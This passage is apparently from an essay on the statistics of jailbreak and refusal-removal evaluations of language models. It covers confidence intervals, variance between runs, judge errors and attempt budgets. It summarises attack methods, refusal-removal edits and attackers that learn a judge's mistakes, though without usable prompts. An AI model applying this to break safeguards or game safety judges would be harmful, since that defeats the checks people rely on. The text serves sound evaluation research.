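A better bound comes from finding the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success on n independent behaviours is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

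upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur's example is a clean result on 520 prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

| Behaviours tested, none successful | Upper bound on the true rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 67% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 2% |

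An attack that succeeds on none of 40 behaviours could still have a true success rate of 7%. By the same rule, an attack that succeeds on all 50 of 50 behaviours could have a true rate as low as 94%.

The n in 3/n has to be the number of behaviours. If 25 attempts on each of 40 behaviours all fail, 3/1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3%, but that bound is valid only if the attempts are independent. Independence can't be checked here, because ρ can't be estimated when every verdict is the same. It is safer to count each behaviour once. No behaviour succeeded within 25 attempts, so ASR@25 is at most about 7%. The success rate per attempt can't be higher than ASR@25, so the same bound applies to it.

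The bootstrap interval is still too narrow when there is only one success. With 1 success on 40 behaviours, it runs from 0% to 7.5%, while the exact Clopper-Pearson interval reaches 13%.

### Narrow intervals around inflated rates

All these intervals describe only how much the rate would change with a different sample of behaviours. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares jailbreaks that make the same number of calls to the target model, drew 2,000 resamples of its harmful requests and states this limit. Its intervals reflect only the finite set of requests, because the resampling reuses responses that the models had already given. A second training run of an attack could produce a different result, and the intervals do not include that variation.

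Intervals for seen behaviours have a more serious fault, because resampling does not remove the effect of fitting the method to them. In the earlier example, 100 configurations each had a true success rate of 30%, and the luckiest scored 46% on 50 seen behaviours. Bootstrapping its 50 verdicts gives an interval from about 32% to 60%, which excludes the true rate.

A longer list does not solve this. With 400 seen behaviours the inflation is smaller, but the interval is also narrower, at about 31% to 41%, and still excludes 30%. Making more attempts on each behaviour would narrow the interval further without moving it towards the rate on new behaviours.

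The measured success rate can be much further off when an attacker has trained on its test behaviours. In the earlier example, the attacker succeeded on 45 of 50 seen behaviours and 20 of 40 held-out ones. The Wilson intervals for these rates are 79% to 96% and 35% to 65%, which do not overlap.

The optimism needs an interval as well. Because the seen and held-out behaviours are different requests, the evaluator cannot pair them and has to add the two variances:

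SE = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 9 points

The interval for the 40-point optimism therefore runs from about 22 to 58 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 40 held-out behaviours, so adding more is the quickest way to narrow the interval.

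## Variation between runs and between groups of behaviours

A behaviour-clustered interval describes one trained attacker or one edited model. Another run of the same method would produce a different attacker or model, with its own success rate. Papers usually make claims about methods, and the interval is too narrow for those claims.

### Ten edits, each made twice

Young repeated every search on the two small Qwen models with a new random seed. The first 30 of each search's 100 trials were random and the later ones built on their results, so a new seed can lead to a quite different edit. Young also halved the batch size in three of the ten repeats because the computer ran out of memory.

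The held-out refusal rate changed significantly between runs for all ten edits (five methods on two models). The median change was 9.4 percentage points and the largest was 25.2. In the first run, ARA left 14.2 points more refusal on the newer model than on the older one (95% interval 11.6 to 16.9, accounting only for the choice of prompts). In the second run, the difference was 0.0. The finding that all five methods left more refusals on the newer model therefore held only in the first run.

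Large differences between methods remained. The choice of method accounted for 94% of the variance in refusal rates among one model's ten edited versions, and for 88% on the other model.

Pairs of runs give a simple estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two runs of edit i. Two independent runs each contribute a variance of σ², so the expected value of dᵢ² is 2σ², and with n pairs

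σ_run = √( Σᵢ dᵢ² / 2n )

Young's ten pairs give an estimate of 9.2 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 16.1. The largest change accounts for 38% of the sum of squares, so the estimate depends heavily on one edit. Still, the sampling error from 972 prompts is at most 1.6 points, far below the lower end of that interval.

Young ran each search only once on the eight larger models and assumed that the 9.2-point standard deviation between runs applied to them too. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2 ≈ 12.9 points. Young treated a change from an older to a newer model as larger than run-to-run noise if it exceeded twice that, or 25.9 points, and only 5 of 16 changes did. After ARA, for example, the newer large Qwen model's refusal rate was 34.4 points higher than the older one's. The interval for that difference is 31.2 to 37.5 points if it accounts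 only for the choice of prompts, and 8.8 to 59.9 points if it also accounts for run-to-run variation.

A constant 9.2 points may be the wrong model, since a refusal rate near 0% has little room to vary. Young also tried a deviation that is constant in log-odds, which in percentage points is

σ_run(p) ≈ 83 × p(1 − p)

This gives about 4 points at a refusal rate of 5% and 21 points at 50%. Under this model, only one of the 16 changes exceeded the threshold, and ARA's 34.4-point change did not. Both models fitted the ten pairs of runs about equally well.

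Either way, the borrowing assumes that searches on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters vary as much as searches on much smaller ones. One comparison suggests that they may. Someone else's public ARA edit of the newer large Qwen model, made with the same default settings, refused 26.4% of the held-out prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's edit. Young used the same seed for every model, so searches with the same range of settings began with the same 30 random trials. Their errors may therefore be related, and the calculation does not account for this.

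### Run, behaviour and attempt

Suppose R independent runs each face the same n behaviours, with m attempts per behaviour. The variance of the average success rate then has three parts:

Var(rate) = σ²_run / R + Var(pᵢ) / n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (Rnm)

The behaviour-clustered calculation includes variation between behaviours and between attempts on the same behaviour, but not variation between runs. Testing more behaviours reduces the error from both included sources, while making more attempts per behaviour reduces only the error from variation between attempts. Only more runs reduce the error from variation between runs.

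In the earlier example with 40 behaviours, 25 attempts on each, a 40% success rate and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the behaviour-clustered standard error was 5.6 points. If the run-to-run deviation is 9 points, the full standard error is

- √(9² + 5.6²) ≈ 10.6 points for one run
- √(9²/3 + 5.6²) ≈ 7.6 points for three runs.

The next table gives the parts in squared percentage points for this and other designs.

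| Runs | Behaviours | Attempts per behaviour | Run part | Behaviour part | Attempt part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 81 | 30 | 1.2 | 10.6 points |
| 1 | 40 | 250 | 81 | 30 | 0.1 | 10.5 points |
| 1 | 400 | 25 | 81 | 3 | 0.1 | 9.2 points |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | 27 | 30 | 0.4 | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 8 | 30 | 0.1 | 6.2 points |
| 3 | 400 | 25 | 27 | 3 | 0.04 | 5.5 points |

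Adding two runs helps more than testing ten times as many behaviours, and making ten times as many attempts barely changes the result. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* used 256 attempts on each of 39 held-out behaviours, almost 10,000 per run. In its least stable setting, two of three runs failed almost completely, which no number of attempts on a single run could have revealed.

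The formula leaves out a smaller variance term, which arises because two runs with the same overall rate may succeed on different behaviours. This term shrinks as R or n grows. An interval from a single run already includes it in the behaviour part, so extra runs help slightly more than the table suggests.

Three runs improve the estimate of the average success rate but are too few to measure the standard deviation between runs reliably. If the runs' success rates are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half to more than six times the estimate. Pooling pairs of runs from several methods and models, as Young did, gives a more stable estimate, provided the standard deviation is similar in all of them.

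### Resampling runs and behaviours together

When there are several runs, the bootstrap can account for variation between runs and between behaviours. In each repetition, the evaluator separately draws runs and behaviours with replacement, then computes the average rate of the drawn runs on the drawn behaviours. The same drawn behaviours are used for every run, since all the runs were tested on the same behaviours.

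*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) used this nested scheme to test a defence for LLM judges. The defence puts untrusted text where a model normally receives results from its tools, in the hope that the model will give it less authority. For each judge, task and version of the prompt, three attacker models each ran six searches from different seeds. Each search developed one attack on 20 items, and the researchers scored its best attack on 60 other items.

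Success rates varied widely between searches. When GPT-5.4 graded mathematics answers without the defence, the average success rate over the 18 searches was 28%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Running only one search per condition could therefore have led to a very different conclusion.

Each of the 10,000 bootstrap repetitions resampled each attacker model's six searches with replacement, then drew 60 items with replacement. The items were the same with and without the defence, so the comparison was paired. On GPT-5.4, the defence raised the attacks' success rate by 31.6 percentage points, with an interval from 13.1 to 49.9. Across all judges and tasks, the defence clearly made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one.

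Gros and Gleave also reported the 75th percentile of the 18 searches, because a real adversary could search several times and keep a good result. For GPT-5.4 this was an increase of 53.8 points, but the same kind of resampling gave an interval from 7.1 to 84.2, about twice as wide as the interval for the average.

Their scheme treats the three attacker models as fixed, so the intervals cover new searches by those models but not searches by a fourth.

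Nested resampling also needs more than a handful of runs. With R runs, the bootstrap estimate of the variance between runs is on average (R − 1)/R of the true value, or two thirds with three runs. With one run, every resample contains the same run, so the estimate is zero.

### Families, categories and attack sources

Outcomes can also be correlated within groups of behaviours. For example, a model may refuse most requests about weapons and comply with most requests about fraud. If a list has 100 behaviours in ten equal categories, and the correlation between two behaviours in the same category is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 100 behaviours give about as much information as 36 independent ones. Resampling whole groups, rather than individual behaviours, accounts for this correlation.

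*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can protect users from housing scams. It used 300 conversations, with 15 variants of each of 20 scenario families, and its bootstrap resampled whole families. GPT-4o raised a false alarm in 12 of the 60 legitimate conversations, or 20%. A Wilson interval that treats the conversations as independent runs from 12% to 32%. Resampling families gave 5% to 40%, as we would expect if all 12 false alarms came from just four families.

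Resampling groups does not always widen an interval. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in 120 of the 240 scam conversations. Resampling families gave an interval of 44.6% to 55.4%, narrower than the 43.7% to 56.3% obtained by treating the conversations as independent. Every family contains the same mix of scams, which can make the families' rates more alike than those of 20 random groups would be.

When groups are large, even a small correlation within them can greatly increase the number of questions a test needs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) re-examined the ten leading models on a capability benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subject categories. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, a paired test would have needed 432 of them to detect such a gap reliably. The correlation within subjects was 0.036,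 but subjects averaged 859 questions, so the design effect was about 32 and the test needed 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. The benchmark was too small to resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models before correcting for this correlation, and six after.

The count depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. It stayed at four with random groups, but was five with halves of subjects and nine with four groups sorted by difficulty. The difficulty grouping is the least convincing, because Kotawala sorted the questions by the same models' scores, and because a new test might sample new subjects but would not sample new levels of difficulty.

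The groups can also be attack methods. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a detector that raises an alarm when incoming attacks do not match any known attack method. They held out each of eleven methods in turn, over several target models and random splits, for a total of 330 configurations. The detector caught 45.8% of the switches to an unseen method. If the 330 configurations were independent, the margin of error would be at most about 5 points, but resampling the held-out methods gave an interval from 33.5% to 62.7%. The wider interval is the relevant one, because the detector is meant to catch methods that do not exist yet, and the test included only eleven held-out methods.

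### Few groups

Resampling at a higher level leaves fewer units, often too few for an ordinary bootstrap. A bootstrap on G groups underestimates the variance by a factor of (G − 1)/G, and its percentiles do not allow for the uncertainty of that variance estimate. If the groups are equal in size and their averages roughly normal, a correct interval is wider than the bootstrap interval by these factors:

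| Groups | Multiplier that replaces 1.96 | Correct width relative to the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| 11 | 2.23 | 1.19 |
| 14 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 2.02 | 1.05 |

Unequal groups, or one group with an extreme result, make the problem worse.

Economists met this problem early, because their data often come from a small number of states or regions. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, showed that standard tests find effects that are not there too often when there are about five to thirty groups. Three remedies are in common use:

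- The evaluator takes the multiplier from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, as in the table.
- In a bootstrap-t, the evaluator divides each resample's deviation from the original estimate by that resample's own standard error, and uses the percentiles of these ratios in place of ±1.96.
- In a wild cluster bootstrap, the evaluator assumes that the true effect is zero, flips the sign of each group's whole deviation at random, and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one.

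For Young's four larger pairs of models, the conclusion depends on how the interval is calculated. After direction-based removal, refusal changed by +10.7, +4.7, +36.9 and −1.2 points from the older to the newer model, an average of +12.8. An ordinary bootstrap over the four pairs gives an interval from about +2 to +29, which suggests that newer models resist removal better. Young used a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and got an interval from −13.9 to +39.5, which includes zero and so does not support that conclusion. A wild bootstrap doesn't support it either. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to the four changes, 4 give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p = 0.25.

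With four groups, even four changes in the same direction could not give a p-value below 2/16 = 0.125. No correction can make up for having so few groups, so the evaluator should show every group's result. It is also useful to repeat the analysis leaving out one group at a time. When Kotawala did this with the 14 subjects, the number of unresolved gaps stayed at six in 11 cases and fell to five in the other three.

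### Choosing the unit

The evaluator should resample whatever the claim generalises over and hold the rest fixed.

| Claim | Resample |
|---|---|
| This attacker works on new behaviours of the same kind | behaviours |
| This method produces attackers that work on new behaviours | runs and behaviours |
| This attacker works on new kinds of harm | categories of harm |
| This detector catches new attack methods | attack methods |
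| Newer models resist refusal removal better | pairs of older and newer models |

The choice can make an interval narrower or wider. In Young's last comparison, adding run-to-run variance moved the ends of the interval by at most 0.1 points, because the spread between the four pairs already included that variance.

An evaluator with only one run cannot resample runs to estimate the variation between them. To avoid overstating the result, the evaluator can either limit the claim to that one attacker or edit, or use a run-to-run deviation from similar experiments and name the source.

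## Judges and attempt budgets

A comparison on held-out behaviours is still unfair if the judge counts the wrong responses as harmful or if one method gets more attempts than another. Adding behaviours or runs does not average out these errors.

### When the training judge also keeps the score

An adaptive loop keeps whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of response, the loop can learn to elicit it for any request, including held-out ones. The optimism may then be close to zero even though the success rates on the optimised and held-out behaviours are both too high.

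HarmBench addresses this problem by holding out the judge as well, with one classifier for developing methods and another for the final score. Mazeika and colleagues also tested classifiers on three kinds of difficult response: refusals that turn into compliance, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text that answers a different request. Many classifiers in use by 2024 handled these badly.

*All you need to break LLMs* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Its attacker trained on StrongREJECT's scores, and the researchers used HarmBench's classifier as a check. The table gives averages over eight target models for the trained attacker and the untrained attack it started from, on held-out behaviours with 512 attempts each.

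| Judge | Untrained | Trained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, cut-off 0.8 (main result) | 37% | 70% | 33 points |
| StrongREJECT, cut-off 0.5 | 86% | almost 100% | 13 points |
| HarmBench classifier | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The trained attacker still leads under the second judge, so it did not only learn StrongREJECT's mistakes. But the lead is less than a third as large. Some of that drop may come from the attacker learning StrongREJECT's errors, and some may come from a ceiling effect, since the untrained attack already succeeded on at least 90% of behaviours against two of the models. The middle row shows that the cut-off alone can have a similar effect.

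### What people find when they read the responses

One of the researchers also checked StrongREJECT by hand, labelling responses that had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or target model had produced them. In the worst case, StrongREJECT overstated the untrained attack's success against a defended model by 213%, giving a rate of 36.7% where the human labels gave 11.7%. That figure is based on 65 flagged responses and one annotator. After a correction for such errors, the trained attacker still clearly outperformed the untrained one.

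Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels of responses from five attacks on four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. In one case, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unaltered requests.

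This result does not mean that judges guess at random on all responses, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only those that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the success rate counts the flagged responses, so errors among them can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest after correction. It samples a great many responses, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

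Adding more judges helps only partly. In the same study, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on responses that the other three judges had all misclassified.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, had people review 500 responses from a small open-weight model, without showing them the judges' verdicts:

| Verdicts | Share that people found harmful |
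|---|---|
| Flagged by Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 14% |
| Flagged by HarmBench's classifier | 79% |
| Flagged by both | 88% |
| Flagged by neither | 3% |

Requiring both judges to agree removed some false alarms, but the judges may also have missed harmful responses (last row). Granite Guardian flagged only 4.4% of all responses, and the harmful ones it caught were about 0.6% of the total. If 3% of the responses that neither judge flagged were harmful (interval 1% to 9%), the judges missed several times as many harmful responses as Granite Guardian caught.

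### Correcting for a judge's errors

Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. With one attempt per behaviour, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that the same judge can treat two target models unequally. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it measures 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. If an evaluator knows both error rates for each model, solving for α recovers the right answer:

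α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

(0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%

Error rates differ in practice. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, scored more than five million responses with two common judges. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by as much as 25% for some attacks and 24% for some target models, even among four models derived from the same original.

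Labelling enough responses to estimate both error rates is expensive, because most failed attempts are uninformative refusals. Schwinn and colleagues therefore label only flagged responses and estimate the judge's precision π, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. If a behaviour has K flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − π)ᴷ

If a judge's precision is 14%, one flagged response has a 14% chance of being a real success, and ten have a 78% chance of including at least one. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent, so if they cluster on certain requests, the corrected rate is still too high. The correction also ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, which lowers the estimate.

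### The arithmetic of retries

An attack that succeeds on 5% of attempts looks weak. Over 150 independent attempts, however, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰ ≈ 99.95%

The success rate of a real attack rarely climbs this fast with more attempts, because behaviours differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of attempts for a tenth of the behaviours, 4% for a fifth, 1% for another fifth, and 0.01% for the remaining half. The average is still 5%. The last column of the table shows an attack that never works, scored by a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes.

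| Attempts per behaviour | Every behaviour at 5% | Mixed difficulty, average 5% | No real successes, 1% judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 36% | 39% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 46% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% | almost 100% |

In the mixed column, the first ten attempts break nearly all of the easy behaviours. After 150 attempts, almost all the unbroken behaviours are in the hardest half, and 850 more attempts add only 9 points. The curve flattens because each round of attempts removes the easiest of the remaining behaviours.

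Biroli ran an attack that keeps trying random variations of a request on 400 AdvBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each. With the stricter sets of labels, as many as 43 requests never produced a harmful response. With the lenient judge, the far end of the success-rate curve depended on the single hardest request. A success rate at a very large budget therefore depends heavily on the few hardest requests in the list, and a different list could give a quite different figure.

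The last column shows why large budgets need a better judge. After 150 attempts, an attack that never works scores 78%, above the 46% for the attack that sometimes works. Nguyen and colleagues give the same calculation for 50 attempts. Here too, clustered errors would usually make the inflation smaller.

### Rankings that change with the judge or the budget

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests. One attack family ranked first of the eight by keyword matching, at 96.0%, and last by an LLM judge, at 2.7%. It scored 62.7% with a trained classifier. The researchers read the responses that the classifier's selection step had chosen for one target model and found that 31 of 50 only restated the request. Keyword matching counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase. Keyword counts have a similar problem in refusal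 removal.

The LLM judge was not always the strictest, since one attack scored 37.3% with it and 0% with the classifier. It was also not fully independent of the attacks. The attack it ranked first used the same LLM to write its prompts, and scored 52.7% with the LLM judge but only 6.7% with the classifier. This may be a sign of judge overfitting, but another attack that used the LLM to guide its search still ranked low. Nobody labelled the responses independently, so it is unclear from the study which judge was right.

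The number and arrangement of attempts also reversed a ranking. On one target model, the researchers changed the budgets of two attacks and scored them with the LLM judge:

| Attack | Original responses per request | Success rate | Revised responses per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 1 | 32% | 5 | 66% |
| Iterative rewriting | up to 25, in five searches | 64% | up to 5, in one search | 16% |

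The rewriting attack went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit. The experiment does not show how much of this change came from the number of responses, because the attack also lost four of its five starting points. The experiment was run only once, so random variation could explain some of the change.

Published comparisons have mixed attempt budgets in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack could choose from 392 responses per request, while the older one had one.

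The fairest baseline for an attack with k attempts is the unaltered request with k attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly varied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The strongest of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges differed and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so this does not prove that the attacks add nothing, but a paper reporting ASR@k needs this baseline.

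Attacks scored on the same number of responses can take different amounts of effort. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one attack that uses the target model's gradients needs 256,000 passes through the model to produce a single scored response. Another attack needs up to 60 scored responses but only about 60,000 passes. Which one is more practical depends on whether the provider limits queries or the attacker lacks computing power. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate, and a curve of success rate against budget allows both comparisons.

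### The best of 36 variants

A budget can also go on trying different versions of an attack. In their study of single-configuration reporting, Maple and colleagues ran 36 variants of one attack, and nine of another, on 100 HarmBench behaviours. They report the best variant, the average, and the union, which is the share of behaviours that at least one variant elicited:

| Attack | Target model | Variants | Best | Average | Union |
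|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |

In the first row, the best figure is five times the average. The typical variant did worse still: 15 of the 36 scored 0%, and the median was 2%. Maple and colleagues summarise the gap with a variant sensitivity measure,

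(best − average) / best = (81 − 15.9) / 81 ≈ 0.80

where 0 means that all variants do equally well. The measure depends on which variants the researchers include. A list padded with hopeless settings lowers the average and makes the best variant look less typical, without changing anything about the attack.

The 81% is also a score on seen behaviours, because Maple and colleagues chose the best variant using the same 100 behaviours. Lucky selection probably adds little to it, since the standard error is about 4 points, the runner-up scored 80%, and the best variant is 65 points above the average. Luck matters much more when variants perform similarly, as in the earlier example of 100 equally good configurations.

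The union needs no such choice, but it uses 36 attempts per behaviour. Comparing it with another attack's single attempt would repeat the mistake in the 392-response example. The judge could also be wrong on any of the 36 attempts. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, an attack that never works would have a union success rate of about 30%.

### When two success rates are comparable

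Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. Comparing the two-year survival rate under one drug with the three-year rate under another fails this condition, however many patients take part, and so does comparing ASR@392 with ASR@1.

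The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately estimate the quantity it is meant to measure. The judge must match the intended definition of success, and its errors must not favour one side. The requests must also be harmful in the intended sense. One category in the list of 160 requests was supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests clearly did, while seven were borderline and two were allowed.

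To check the conditions, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts it gets. Held-out behaviours help only with establishing which population the test represents. Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply the conditions to testing that only looks for examples of failure.

### How much noise is acceptable

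Beyer and colleagues criticise current practice at length but also give reasons to tolerate some of its flaws. Attacks on LLMs are expensive, and small test sets let academic groups try ideas quickly. Fifty requests were enough to show that adaptive attacks could reach very high success rates, because the effect was so large. Language is ambiguous, so no judge will be perfect, and automatic judges are the only kind that scales. Other fields have also advanced with poor measures, such as image generation, which improved rapidly even though critics found that its standard metrics were biased and often disagreed with human perception.

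Cost is a strong argument for tolerating random error when the effect is large. If half of 150 requests succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%, which is narrow enough to detect a 40-point improvement but not a 5-point one. Cost does not justify unequal attempt budgets or a judge that favours one method, because adding requests does not reduce those errors.

Reducing them also takes fairly little effort. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence, and scoring everything with more than one judge. Running the judges takes little compute compared with running the attacks. If researchers also save every response in order, as Nguyen and colleagues advise, others can recompute the success rate at a smaller budget or with a better judge without rerunning the attack.
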